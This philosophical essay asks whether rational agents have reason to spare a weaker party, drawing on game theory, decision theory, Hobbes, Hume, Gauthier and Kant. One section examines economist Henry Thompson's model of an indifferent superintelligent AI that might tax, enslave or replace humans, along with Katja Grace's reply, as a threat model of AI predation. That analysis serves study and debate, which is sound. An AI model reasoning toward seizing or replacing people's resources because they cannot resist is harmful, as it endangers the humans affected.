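# Do rational agents cooperate regardless of relative power?

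## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent has any reason to cooperate with someone who can neither help it nor hurt it. For example, a powerful civilization might find a defenceless one living on metals and farmland that the newcomers could use. The weaker people cannot fight back, now or later, and the newcomers could take everything they own. Kind newcomers would leave them alone. The question is whether newcomers who reason well about how to get what they want, but do not care about the weaker people's welfare, would also have a reason to hold back.

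The question is whether rational agents cooperate whatever their power relative to the other party. Discussions of this tend to confuse that claim with two others. One is that cooperation benefits equals, and hardly anyone denies that it often does. Evidence about equals doesn't settle the question, though, because equals can punish each other for bad behaviour. The other is that rational agents become benevolent, so that if they thought clearly enough, they would come to care about other people for those people's own sake. But a civilization could spare its weaker neighbour without feeling any affection for it, just as a shopkeeper can honour a refund to a customer he dislikes. In the opening case, "cooperate" mostly means restraint, which means not taking what one could take.

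### Two senses of "rational"

The answer depends largely on what rationality includes. On the narrow view, it is instrumental rationality, which means choosing well given one's goals, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and illustrates failure with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man who intends to live knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, but his reasoning has gone badly wrong. By contrast, a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else and presses the button that will start one has attitudes that fit together perfectly.

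On the narrow view of rationality, a civilization that wants only metals makes no mistake when it digs up its neighbour's cities, if that is the best way to get them. Digging would be irrational only if restraint served the civilization's own goals better. People often trace this view to David Hume, who wrote that it is not against reason to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger. Some scholars think Hume went further and denied that reason governs action at all, even the choice of means.

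Immanuel Kant thought that rationality requires more than pursuing your ends effectively. A hypothetical imperative applies only if you have a certain end. For example, you should take the law school admission test if you intend to go to law school, but not if you give up that plan. A categorical imperative applies whatever your ends are. The encyclopedia's example is "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance." On Kant's view, you have a reason to help even if helping serves nothing that you want. If Kant is right, rationality requires you to have some ends, and a strong agent could pursue its goals with perfect efficiency and still be irrational.

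Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are any such requirements. Philippa Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want, and it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to obey them. On the other side, Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, anyone who accepts only the narrow view has a serious problem. Her argument wouldn't yet help the weak civilization, though, because reason might require some ends without requiring the end of sparing the weak. A Kantian needs a further argument to show that reason requires that end too.

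So the answer to the opening question may well be yes on one meaning of "rational" and no on the other. Someone who argues for cooperation from Kant can grant that the strong gain nothing by sparing the weak, while someone who argues from instrumental rationality has to show that they gain something.

### The prisoner's dilemma, two-sided and one-sided

The standard tool for thinking about cooperation among self-interested agents is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, played once, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The usual story has two prisoners deciding whether to confess. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, told a version with money that makes the structure easier to see. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each can defect by taking $1,000 and keeping it, or cooperate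 by leaving it. A player who cooperates gets no reward for doing so, but the other player receives $1,000,000.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You $1,000,000; other $1,000,000 | You $0; other $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You $1,001,000; other $0 | You $1,000; other $1,000 |

In either column, you get $1,000 more by defecting. The same is true for the other player, so two players who reason this way get $1,000 each when they could have had a million each. Game theorists say that defection "dominates" cooperation because it is better whatever the other side does. The dollars stand for whatever the player values, which needn't be selfish. If the strong civilization cared a good deal about the weak one, the payoffs would already reflect that concern, and there might be no dilemma.

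The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma when the two players differ. Each must do better by defecting whatever the other does, and each must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neither condition compares one player's payoffs with the other's, so two players with very unequal power and stakes can still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

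In a one-sided version of this game, the strong agent still chooses between taking $1,000 and leaving it so that the weak agent gets $1 million, but the weak agent has no choice to make.

| Strong agent's choice | Strong agent gets | Weak agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Spares** | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Takes** | $1,000 | $0 |

This is half of Lewis's game, and the missing half gave the strong agent its reason to want cooperation, so it no longer prefers the cooperative outcome to the alternative. Sparing the weak agent creates far more total value, if one is willing to add the two agents' payoffs, but the strong agent, which makes the decision, gets none of it. Economists study a similar game called the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In experiments, most people in the dictator's role give something away. Economists usually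 attribute this to altruism and a taste for fairness, so the experiments are weak evidence about what a rational agent without those tastes would do.

With two active players, repetition can sustain cooperation. Suppose that after each round there is some chance of another, and that both players follow Grim, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Someone who defects gains an extra $1,000 now and loses $999,000 in every later round, since mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays $1,000. At these stakes, a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing after each round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Gentler strategies can work too, such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

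Even between equals, repeated play does not guarantee cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In open-ended play, permanent mutual defection is also stable, because a player who expects the other always to defect can do no better than defect too. John Nash saw much of this in the early 1950s, when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues often cooperated, but Nash pointed out that this left open whether a rational player would defect in a game played once.

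In the one-sided game none of this machinery has anything to work on. The strong agent gains $1,000 by taking in the first round, and again in the second, and the weak agent has no move with which to make it regret either. A longer future just means more rounds of taking. (In the opening case there may be no second round at all, because the first could finish off the weaker side.)

Players can be unequal without one being helpless, and in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out how much inequality cooperation can survive. In their model, players receive an income each round and decide how much of it to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Full cooperation can last only if every player expects to gain more from the others' future contributions than from withholding now. Suppose two players' contributions grow by a factor of 1.6, a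 value the researchers used in their simulations. For each unit contributed, the contributor loses 0.2 overall and the partner gains 0.8. If one player's income is more than four times the other's, the richer player is therefore better off with no pot, and repeating the game won't keep it contributing. With a smaller gap, the poorer player's future contributions can be valuable enough to keep the richer one cooperating. Inequality can also be beneficial when one player is more productive, since giving that player the larger income raised total earnings in an online experiment.

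One-sided choices also occur in ordinary exchange. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. If I help you today, then tomorrow you alone choose whether to help me, and you have already had my help. I foresee this and stay at home, so we both lose our harvests. Two neighbours can hope to fix the problem over many seasons, because each can withhold help the next year, but the weak civilization has no help to withhold.

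### Three decision theories and an exact copy

The argument so far has assumed that each player treats the other's choice as fixed while deciding. Some decision theorists reject that assumption, and an example shows why. Two players are exact copies of each other and know that they reason identically, but they sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The payoffs are those of Lewis's game. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) used this case, with the same payoffs, in *Functional Decision Theory* to compare three ways of choosing.

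Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected results. My choice has no effect on my copy, so the probability that it cooperates is the same whether I cooperate or defect. Defecting therefore puts me exactly $1,000 ahead. CDT recommends defection, and the copies leave with $1,000 each. Cooperating would be a sign that my copy had cooperated too, but wouldn't cause it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious".

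Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. From my choice I learn that my copy almost certainly made the same one, so I can expect about a million dollars if I cooperate and about a thousand if I defect. Under EDT, then, I should cooperate. The copy needn't be exact. Lewis calculated how reliably one player's choice must match the other's, on average, for cooperating to be the better choice under EDT. With these payoffs, the reliability must exceed 50.05 percent. If the sure sum were worth half as much as the large one, the threshold would be 75 percent by the same formula.

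Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses "logical decision theory" (LDT) for a family of newer theories which hold that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares defend one of these, functional decision theory (FDT). They illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too. Likewise, my copy and I are running the same calculation. If its output is "cooperate", we both cooperate and get a million each, so that should be its output. The agent cooperates because it would be "personally better off", not out of kindness.

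LDT and EDT agree about the copy, but they disagree about a hypothetical case in which a lesion both makes people fond of smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. You should not smoke according to the standard version of EDT, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. The lesion doesn't depend on your reasoning, so under FDT you may as well smoke. A statistical link with another agent is therefore not enough for an LDT agent to treat the other's choice as tied to its own. The two must share some reasoning, or one must be predicting the other.

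Defenders of CDT know that their agents end up with less money. They reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that an act isn't rational merely because those who do it end up rich. They can also grant that it would be wise to turn oneself into a cooperator beforehand, while holding that the cooperative act itself is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody in the story punishes a way of thinking, and that an agent only has to cooperate to get the million. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that some variants of CDT also recommend cooperation here. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are and however certain they are of deciding alike. Philosophers have not settled the question since.

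Even if EDT or LDT were correct, the strong civilization could still lack a reason to spare the weak one. If the weak agent is an exact copy of the strong one but has no move, and the strong agent takes its own strength as settled, all three theories recommend taking. Sparing the copy neither causes the strong agent any benefit nor gives it evidence of one, and no output of their shared procedure brings it a million dollars, because the copy has no million to give. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation, may choose differently. For other strong agents, correlation can give a reason to spare the weak only if the correlation is with a third agent that can benefit the strong one.

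## The view that cooperation depends on rough equality

Many philosophers would say that the newcomers in the opening case have no reason to hold back. On their view, rational cooperation is a bargain in which each side gives something up to get what it wants from the other, so a side with nothing to give cannot take part. They usually conclude that cooperation needs parity, meaning power equal enough that each party can gain or lose much by what the other does.

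### Hobbes and Hume on power

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), began by observing that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength, because almost everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, which he considered the best sign that a thing has been shared out equally.

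This equality leads first to war and then to peace. Two people who want the same thing can both hope to get it, so they become enemies, and each is safest if he attacks first. Nobody farms or builds much, because somebody else may take the result. But since nobody can win outright, everyone also has a reason to stop. People are inclined to peace because they fear death and want a comfortable life, and they can use reason to find terms they could agree on.

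Hobbes also considered someone whom nobody could threaten. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, he argued that people gave up their natural right to rule everyone else only because none of them could enforce it. A man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the rest as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining why God may let an innocent man like Job suffer, but he based God's right on power alone, so the same argument would cover a civilization that nobody could resist.

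Hume reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Of Justice*, section three of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that the rules of justice, mainly rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. To show this, he imagined situations in which they would be useless. If nature gave everyone everything they wanted, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat, no matter who owns it.

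Hume then imagined a species living among us that was rational, but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not owe them justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted. Our relations with them would consist only of command and obedience, which he did not count as society because society "supposes a degree of equality".

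The promise of gentle treatment doesn't help here, because it depends on our compassion, which Hume said would be the creatures' only protection, and the newcomers have no compassion for the weaker civilization. Hume was also wary about who really fits his description. He thought that animals plainly do, but that Europeans had been "tempted" to imagine that American Indians did too, and had then thrown off all restraint in dealing with them. He wrote that men in many countries treated women almost as slaves, yet women commonly managed to win a share of the rights of society. Evidently, people who would profit from another group's helplessness are not good judges of whether that group is helpless.

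### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Hobbes thought that people needed a common power to make them keep the peace. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people would keep their bargains without one. He accepted the narrow view of rationality and began from the problem that the prisoner's dilemma illustrates.

Gauthier's solution was to ask which disposition would benefit an agent most. A straightforward maximizer always does what serves it best at that moment, so it defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, as long as the terms are reasonably fair and it does better than it would if nobody cooperated, and it defects against everyone else.

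If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would clearly do better than straightforward ones. In Lewis's game, constrained maximizers would get $1,000,000 when they met each other, while straightforward maximizers would get $1,000 whoever they met. Gauthier thought real people are only "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but are sometimes wrong. Constrained maximizers will therefore sometimes cooperate with someone who defects.

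Whether constraint is still the better strategy depends on how often that happens. Suppose that being exploited yields 0, mutual defection 1, mutual cooperation 2 and exploiting a cooperator 3, and that half the population are constrained maximizers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one. Compared with mutual defection, a constrained maximizer gains 1 with probability *p*/2 and loses 1 with probability *q*/2, while a straightforward maximizer gains 2 with probability *q*/2. Constraint is therefore the better strategy if *p* is more than three times *q*. With Lewis's payoffs, which make mutual cooperation far more valuable, *p* only has to be about 0.2 percent larger than *q*.

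The most disputed step in Gauthier's argument is his claim that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it when the time comes. Defenders of CDT reject this, as they do in the case of the exact copy.

Even if Gauthier was right about this, his argument gives the strong agent no reason to spare the weak one. Constraint benefits you because other people see that you are constrained and cooperate with you. A helpless agent may see perfectly well that you are constrained, but it can do nothing for you. In the one-sided game, no outcome is better for the strong agent than taking the $1,000, so there is no bargain for it to keep.

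Gauthier did limit what people may do to each other before they bargain. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier's version of a rule from John Locke forbids making others worse off, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. It doesn't require helping them. This rule would protect the weaker civilization if the newcomers had a reason to follow it. But Gauthier's reason for following it is that people won't willingly make or keep bargains with someone who has just robbed them, and the newcomers don't want a bargain with the people they rob.

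Whether Gauthier's theory includes the weak depends on whether the other parties would gain by including them. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so small children and comatose patients are not excluded just because they cannot consent. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind.

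### The objection that this abandons the vulnerable

Many critics consider that a good reason to reject the theory. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) discusses what he calls the Vulnerability Objection, that a system of justice built on mutual advantage would give the most vulnerable members of society none of its protections. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, reports that Vanderschraaf counts people as vulnerable if their own efforts cannot add anything to what cooperation produces. He also notes that Vanderschraaf makes the same objection to Hume's theory in *Strategic Justice*.

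The objection may well show that mutual advantage is a poor account of justice, but it doesn't show that strong agents have a reason to spare the weak. Someone can think the strong have no such reason and still agree that this would be terrible for the weak.

Vanderschraaf's reply to the objection is more relevant, because it tries to supply a self-interested reason to help the vulnerable. He describes a repeated game in which one person needs help and another can provide it. Most people are sometimes in one position and sometimes in the other, but the vulnerable always need help and can never provide it. A group can still settle on the practice of helping whoever is in need and refusing later help to anyone who breaks the rule. For example, a farmer might bring food to a bedridden neighbour who can give him nothing in return, because otherwise the rest of the village wouldn't help with his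 harvest.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* uses this model to rebut the charge that a mutual advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable. The model shows only that protection is possible, and whether the vulnerable actually get it depends on circumstances. The villagers could instead help only those who can help them back, and that arrangement would be just as stable. The reply also requires that the farmer need the village, because newcomers who need nobody's help would lose nothing if everyone withdrew it.

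### Cooperation as the gap in power grows

If cooperation is a bargain, it should become harder to sustain as one side's contribution shrinks. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) tests this with models of repeated play. In each round, each player can help the other at a cost *c*. Between equals, this help is worth *b*. Between unequal players, the stronger one's help is worth (1 + α)*b* and the weaker one's (1 − α)*b*, where α measures the gap in power. The stronger player therefore gets less back than an equal would for the same cost.

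Players in the model either follow Tit for Tat or always defect, and after each round there is a probability *w* of another. A stronger player who defects against a Tit for Tat partner gets (1 − α)*b* once and then nothing. If it cooperates, it gets (1 − α)*b* − *c* in every round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*). So cooperation is stable only if

*w* > *c* / ((1 − α)*b*).

In many of their calculations, the researchers set *b* to 1 and *c* to 0.4. With those values, equals need at least a 40 percent chance of another round to sustain cooperation. When α is 0.5, the players need at least an 80 percent chance. Once α reaches 0.6, even certainty of another round is not enough, because at that point the weaker player's help is worth only what the stronger player gives up to earn it. Mutual defection, by contrast, is stable at every level of inequality.

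Colnaghi and colleagues also modelled a population in which each player is sometimes the stronger party and sometimes the weaker. Players could choose to cooperate only with equals, or with everyone except those weaker than themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these selective strategies almost never did best. When another round was likely enough, players did best by playing Tit for Tat with everyone, whatever their own power. This looks better for the weak, but the strategy is stable only above the same threshold as before, where the stronger player already gains from the weaker one's help. In the snowdrift game, where one player can do a shared job alone but both would rather the other did it, players often did better by cooperating with equals and superiors and exploiting inferiors. In both games, cooperation became rarer as the gap in power grew.

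These are models of evolution, in which successful strategies spread without anyone having to reason. By contrast, in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had 167 biology students in Germany play 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents, mutual defection paid each 10, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 50 while the cooperator got nothing. In each group, a central player faced two others separately. Seventeen groups had only these three players. In the other 29, a fourth student sat idle and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the two partners for the idle student.

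The researchers counted central players as extortionate if they cooperated at least 10 percent less than their partners but still gave those partners an incentive to cooperate. Of the 29 central players with the power to replace people, 13 met this definition, compared with 1 of the 17 without that power.

| Groups where the central player could replace partners | Extortionate central player (13 groups) | Other central player (16 groups) |
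|---|---|---|
| Central player cooperated | 37.1% of the time | 51.9% |
| Partners cooperated | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| Central player earned per interaction | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Partners earned per interaction | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Players who extorted their partners tended to earn more, and partners who resisted were usually soon replaced. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) described an earlier experiment in which extortion earned less than generosity, because people punished extortioners by refusing to cooperate fully. People lose much more by refusing when the other player can send them away with nothing.

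The 2016 experiment supports part of the parity view. Many players in the strong position exploited it and did better as a result. A slight majority did not, perhaps out of the same taste for fairness that people show in the dictator game. The partners also had some leverage, because their cooperation was worth up to 50 cents a round to the central player. They cooperated more in the groups with replacement than in those without. Inequality did not end cooperation in this experiment, but it often made the terms much worse for the weaker side.

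### Whether the weak have something to offer

Two parties can bargain without being equally powerful, as long as the weaker one has something that the stronger one wants and can't get more easily by force. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argued that people would probably meet this condition even when facing an AI far stronger than they are. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and whose goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc, but Thompson then supposes that they can't.

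In his first case without punishment, several such AIs control different areas, and people can move some of their production from one to another, so an AI that takes everything drives them away. In his second case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave, but people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson borrowed this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who have a stake in their subjects' output because they can keep taking some of it.

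The same calculation applies to both cases. Suppose taking everything gives the AI 10 now and 1 in every later period, while taking a moderate share gives it 4 in every period. Let δ be the value today of one unit in the next period. Restraint gives the AI 6 less now and 3 more in each later period, so it is worthwhile if δ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan.

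In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and promising to produce more if the AI pays in advance. A patient enough AI pays. If it does, Thompson's payoffs give people their best possible outcome, because the AI trades with them, whereas the single ruler only takes. Yet he describes people as worse off here than under the single ruler. He concludes that full predation occurs only when people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also impatient.

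That conclusion depends on human output staying worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources. In Thompson's model, patience protects people only because they are the best source of zinc. An AI that ruins people gets 1 per period afterwards, and it cannot remove them and use their land and energy itself. If it could, and doing so brought in 5 per period, it would prefer removing people to taxing them. A more patient AI would prefer this more strongly, because it cares more about the extra 1 it would gain over taxing in every later period.

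Thompson expects people to stay useful because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI mines zinc better than people do, it may have better uses for its time, such as interstellar engineering, and can leave the mining to them. This is a good reason to trade with people who will be there anyway. But people need food and space, and if machines could produce more zinc from the same resources, the AI would do better to replace the people. Thompson thinks an AI that needed nothing from humans would have little reason to steal. He also thinks people might bribe it to stop harming them through side effects such as pollution, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

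Even where the model works, the single ruler shows little restraint. It never pays for anything. Thompson grants that it might enslave people, and says it would then feed, educate and heal them as far as this increased their output.

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, also thinks that the weak have more to offer than the parity view suggests. She argues that ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes and chasing away other insects. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, mostly in sugar. We can't force ants to do this work, and we don't buy it because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. An AI could tell us both, so Grace rejects the argument that a powerful AI would not trade with us because we don't trade with ants.

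Grace's argument is good against the claim that weakness alone rules out trade, but it doesn't show, and she doesn't claim, that the weak will always have something to sell. Ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything that people do at some point. Grace concedes that we would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. If we could offer to spare the ants in our kitchen in return for their leaving, both sides would gain.

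The weaker civilization could make the same offer and move off the land that the newcomers want to mine. This would save the newcomers the effort of removing its people by force, so purely self-interested newcomers would have some reason to let them leave alive. But the newcomers would concede no more in return than saving that effort is worth to them, and the stronger they are, the less effort removal is likely to take.

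## Kant's argument that indifference to the weak cannot be a universal law

Immanuel Kant denied that our duties to other people depend on what they can offer us. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tried to derive such duties from a categorical imperative. He did not think it applied only to human beings, and wrote that the command not to lie is "not valid for men alone". If he was right, the imperative applies to the newcomers too.

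### The universal law test

Kant's imperative is to act only on a maxim that you could will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, and it includes both the act and its purpose. Korsgaard (1996), in *The Sources of Normativity*, shows why the purpose matters with an example from Plato. It is wrong for me to refuse to return your weapon because I want to keep it, but not wrong to refuse because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. The act is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the act and the purpose fit together.

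To apply the test, you state your maxim and imagine a world in which everyone acts on it as reliably as if it were a law of nature. You then ask whether such a world is possible. Kant thought that a world in which everyone makes lying promises to get money is impossible, because nobody would believe a promise, so nobody could get money by making one. Philosophers call this a contradiction in conception. If the world is possible, you ask whether you could will it to exist, given what else you must will as a rational being. If you couldn't, there is a contradiction in the will. Kant held that it is wrong to act on a maxim that fails at either stage.

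In one of Kant's examples of a contradiction in the will, a man would rather enjoy himself than develop his talents. A world of such people could exist, but in Kant's view the man cannot will it. Kant thought that a rational being necessarily wants its abilities developed, because they are useful for all kinds of purposes.

Kant's next example is a prosperous man who sees other people struggling with hardships he could easily relieve and thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He won't take anything from them, but he won't help them either. Kant admitted that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this. But he thought the man could not will it as a universal law, because situations may arise in which he needs other people's love and sympathy. He would then will that others help him while also willing a law that leaves him no hope of their help.

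Kant's argument rests on a conflict between two things the man wills when he imagines indifference as a universal law. Because the law is only imagined, the conflict doesn't depend on other people retaliating. If the man walks past a beggar today, nobody need treat him any worse tomorrow. The argument might therefore work where repeated games and bargains failed, because the beggar doesn't need any power over him.

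The newcomers in the opening case behave worse than the prosperous man, who leaves other people's property alone. Their maxim is roughly to take what they want from anyone who can't stop them. We can conceive of a world in which everyone follows this maxim, so it involves no contradiction in conception. If everyone took whatever they wanted from anyone, nobody could hold on to anything, and taking would be pointless. But the newcomers' maxim only permits taking from the helpless, so they could keep their metals even if everyone followed it. If their maxim fails, it has to fail in the same way as the prosperous man's, because they cannot will a law under which somebody stronger could rob them.

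### An agent that expects never to need help

Kant's argument depends on whether the strong agent might one day be weak. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, agreed with Kant that we ought to promote other people's happiness, but raised two objections to his proof.

His first objection was that Kant could not know without experience that everyone in need wants help. A man might value his independence so much that he would put up with any hardship rather than owe anything to anyone. The second objection, which is more important here, was that even if everyone in distress wants help at the time, "a strong man, after balancing the chances of life," may decide that he and people like him would gain more if everyone were selfish, because benevolence would probably bring them "more trouble than profit".

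For example, suppose I expect to need help once in my life and to meet a hundred people I could help. I would gain 100 from being helped and lose 2 each time I helped someone. If everyone helps, I gain 100 and lose 200, so I do better in a world where nobody helps. Someone poorer might expect to need help five times and to be able to give it twenty times. She would gain 500 and lose 40. If willing a law just means preferring the world in which everyone follows it, she can't will universal indifference, but I can, and the newcomers could even more easily.

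The philosopher Barbara Herman objected to this reading of Kant in a 1984 paper. According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), a detailed commentary on the paper, she thought the reading turned beneficence into a kind of insurance. People more willing to take risks would then have less of a duty to help, and Kant plainly didn't want morality to depend on someone's appetite for risk.

Herman's own version relies on the idea that whoever wills an end must also will the means to it. An agent's means are its own powers, the things it can use and the help of others. It also has some ends that it can't give up, because it needs them to act as a rational agent at all. She calls these "true needs". No agent with limited powers can be sure of always meeting them alone, so none can will a world in which help is never available, however unlikely it is to need that help.

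Herman also considers a "negative Stoic", who is much like Sidgwick's independent man. He promises to give up any end that he could achieve only with help. Herman answers that he would have to rank independence above everything else he cares about, whatever happened to him, and that he doesn't control what happens to him. He might even need other people's help to resist temptation and stick to his policy.

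Herman's argument has an important advantage over the idea that cooperation is a bargain, because it applies even if the newcomers need nothing from the civilization whose land they want. They only have to be the kind of agent that might need help from someone. Any real civilization probably is, however strong, since a disease, an accident or a more powerful rival could leave it helpless.

Herman may not have escaped the insurance calculation, as the commentary complains. To give an everyday example of my own, anyone who drives to the shop for milk accepts a small risk of dying, although staying alive is surely one of the ends Herman has in mind.

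If that is rational, a strong agent might also accept a tiny risk of dying unaided in exchange for everything that the weak own. Herman could answer that the driver still wants an ambulance to come if he crashes. But the strong agent can also want help in an emergency, as long as it still prefers a world in which nobody helps anyone and accepts that it may need help and not get it.

So Herman and Sidgwick disagree about what willing a law involves. If it means preferring one world to another on the whole, the strong agent can will universal indifference. If it means endorsing the law in every situation that might arise, including when the agent is dying and nobody helps, then probably no agent with limited powers can will it. The second meaning is closer to Kant's, but someone who accepts only the narrow view of rationality has no reason to adopt it.

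Herman also concedes that there could be rational beings that don't depend on others as humans do, and that they would have no duty of beneficence. The categorical imperative would still bind them, but it would give them different duties. An agent that could never need anyone would then be free to ignore the weak, much as Hobbes thought irresistible power gave God the right to rule.

Even for dependent agents, the duty to help covers only true needs, which excludes many ordinary favours. An agent may also refuse to give help that would threaten its own ability to act. The newcomers could try to narrow their principle, for example by willing help only among civilizations as advanced as their own.

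### From my humanity to yours

Kant had another argument that doesn't mention need. Under his Formula of Humanity, we must treat every human being as an end, and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to choose one's ends by reason, so the formula would also protect rational beings from other planets.

Sidgwick also doubted this argument. Kant told us to value people as rational beings, but what people want depends largely on desires that don't come from reason. It is hard to see why respecting someone's reason should commit us to helping them get what they merely happen to want.

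Korsgaard's version of the argument starts with the agent's own desires. A person who wants something can ask whether the desire is a good reason to act. To answer, she needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on, and that principle expresses how she sees herself, perhaps as a mother, a soldier or a scientist. Korsgaard calls this self-conception a practical identity.

Nothing in the argument so far requires anyone to be moral. Someone who sees herself as the steward of her own interests would follow the law of an egoist. Korsgaard accepts this. She uses "categorical imperative" only for the requirement to act on some law, which doesn't establish what she calls the "moral law", the requirement to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together.

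Korsgaard then asks why any practical identity matters. A soldier can stop caring about being a soldier, but with no practical identity at all she would have no reasons and couldn't act. She needs one because she is a reflective agent, which is roughly what Kant meant by humanity. Korsgaard argues that if the soldier takes any of her reasons seriously, she must also value the humanity they all come from.

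Critics have replied that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for every crime but isn't criminal. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers that valuing a person just means treating what matters to them as worth pursuing. When I pursue something only because it matters to me, I already value myself in this sense.

Even if the newcomers must value their own humanity, they could still ask why they should value anyone else's. Consistency requires them to admit that the weaker civilization's humanity gives that civilization reasons, just as theirs gives them reasons, but it doesn't require them to share those reasons. Korsgaard grants this objection and has given two different answers to it.

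In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard argues that reasons are never private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that no one else could, even in principle, understand. She thinks reasons are public in a similar way, so other people's reasons can affect us as directly as their words do. If you call my name, I can keep walking, but then I am ignoring you. Or suppose I am tormenting you and you ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" I realize that I would resent it and think my tormentor had an obligation to stop. I would think so because I am a person, and since you are a person too, I have the same obligation to you.

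The comparison with language seems too weak to support this conclusion. It may show that I must be able to understand your reasons, but I can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to save his queen, and she takes it anyway. The question about the tormentor is more persuasive, because most people would think that he ought to stop. But the newcomers could dislike being tormented, and do everything possible to prevent it, without thinking that their tormentor had any reason to stop.

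In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard compares humanity to citizenship. I can perhaps value my intelligence without caring about yours, but if I claim a right to vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny that your citizenship gives you the same right. She thinks an agent who treats its ends as good claims a similar standing, as a lawmaker whose choices others must respect. Since it claims this standing on the basis of being rational, it must grant the same standing to every other rational being. On this view, using force on someone denies them that standing, much as taking away their vote would deny their standing as a citizen.

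This would give the weaker civilization the protection it needs. A citizen's vote doesn't depend on her wealth or strength, so the newcomers would have a reason to leave the land alone even if they were certain they would never need help. Korsgaard goes further and argues that animals are also ends in themselves, because we treat our own natural interests as worth satisfying and animals have such interests too. Her view would therefore protect the creatures to whom Hume thought we owed no justice.

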